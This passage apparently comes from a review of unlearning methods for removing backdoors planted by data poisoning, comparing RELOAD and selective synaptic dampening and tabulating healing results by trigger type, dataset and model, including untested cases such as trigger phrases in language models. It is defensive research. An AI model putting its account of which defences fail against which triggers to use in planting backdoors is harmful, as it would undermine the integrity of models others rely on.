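knowledge value = (|gradient on deleted data| + ε) / (|gradient on all data| + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. RELOAD resets the weights with the lowest values to random numbers and fine-tunes the network on the remaining data. Newatia and colleagues reason that a small gradient on the deleted data means the weight already fits that data well. The rule therefore looks for low sensitivity, where dampening looks for high sensitivity. It also adds up the gradients before removing their signs, so gradients from different images can cancel.

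In the toy model, the two rules choose opposite weights. The example has 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are poisoned and 10 of those are discovered, and it ignores the first small step. The trigger weight's knowledge value is 0.1, because the discovered inputs supply a tenth of its total gradient. The ordinary weight's value is about 0.00015, because clean inputs supply nearly all of its gradient. RELOAD would therefore reset the ordinary weight and leave the trigger weight alone. The toy model exaggerates the problem, because its clean gradients have not settled near zero as they would after full training. But it still shows that a low knowledge value is a poor sign that a weight carries a backdoor.

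RELOAD nevertheless worked on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. With 100 poisoned images, it restored high accuracy on them at every discovery rate, including 10%. On poisoned CIFAR-100 data, Bad Teacher did better but took much more computation. Fine-tuning on the remaining data could bring the backdoor back. The test was also easier than one with 1,000 poisoned images, since 100 is the smallest number in the benchmark.

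In their main comparison of RELOAD with selective synaptic dampening, Newatia and colleagues used ordinary data. Each method removed a random 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images, and its accuracy on those images was then compared with that of a retrained network. RELOAD differed by 0.30 percentage points and dampening by 74.17. A method that barely changed the network differed by only about 18 points, so dampening must have destroyed most of the network's ability. This agrees with the REM results on irregular data, but it is weak evidence of which method is better at removing a trigger.

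### The evidence by attack and model

The table covers methods that score parameters on poisoned and comparison data. Where it gives two healing figures, the first is for Fisher information and the second is for the unsquared output norm. Both figures use *Potion*'s search.

| Attack | Data | Model | Measure | Outcome | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ResNet-9 and WideResNet | Fisher; unsquared norm | 87.52%; 93.72% healed | Schoepf and colleagues |
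| Fixed patch | Imagenette | Vision transformer | Fisher; unsquared norm | 85.99%; 97.28% healed | Schoepf and colleagues |
| Fixed patch | ImageNet | Vision transformer | Fisher; unsquared norm | 68.13%; 70.83% healed | Schoepf and colleagues |
| Random-corner patch | Imagenette | Vision transformer | Fisher; unsquared norm | 74.67%; 97.67% healed | Schoepf and colleagues |
| Random-corner patch | ImageNet | Vision transformer | Fisher; unsquared norm | 69.74%; 96.87% healed | Schoepf and colleagues |
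| Sine wave | Imagenette | Vision transformer | Fisher; unsquared norm | 28.75%; 80.78% healed | Schoepf and colleagues |
| Sine wave | ImageNet | Vision transformer | Fisher; unsquared norm | 75.74%, with a large loss of accuracy; 68.00% healed | Schoepf and colleagues |
| Fixed patch, 10% or 20% of data poisoned | CIFAR-10 | CLIP, DINOv3 and vision transformer | *Potion* with a stricter stopping level | Clean accuracy fell to between 10.1% and 27.1% | Mozafari and colleagues |
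| Random mislabelling and two-class swaps | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | *Potion* | Failed, often with severe loss of accuracy | Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues |
| Altered traffic sequence | Tor traffic | Website classifier | Fisher | 83.24% accuracy on mixed test data with known sites, 79.48% with unknown sites | Yuan and colleagues |
| Sine wave or random-corner patch | Any | Convolutional network | Any | No test found | – |
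| Different trigger in every image | Any | Any | Any | No test found | – |
| Backdoor written directly into the weights | Any | Any | Any | No test found | – |
| Trigger phrase | Text | Language model | Importance ratio for single weights | No test found | – |
| Any trigger | Any | Any | Dampening with the model Fisher | No test found | – |
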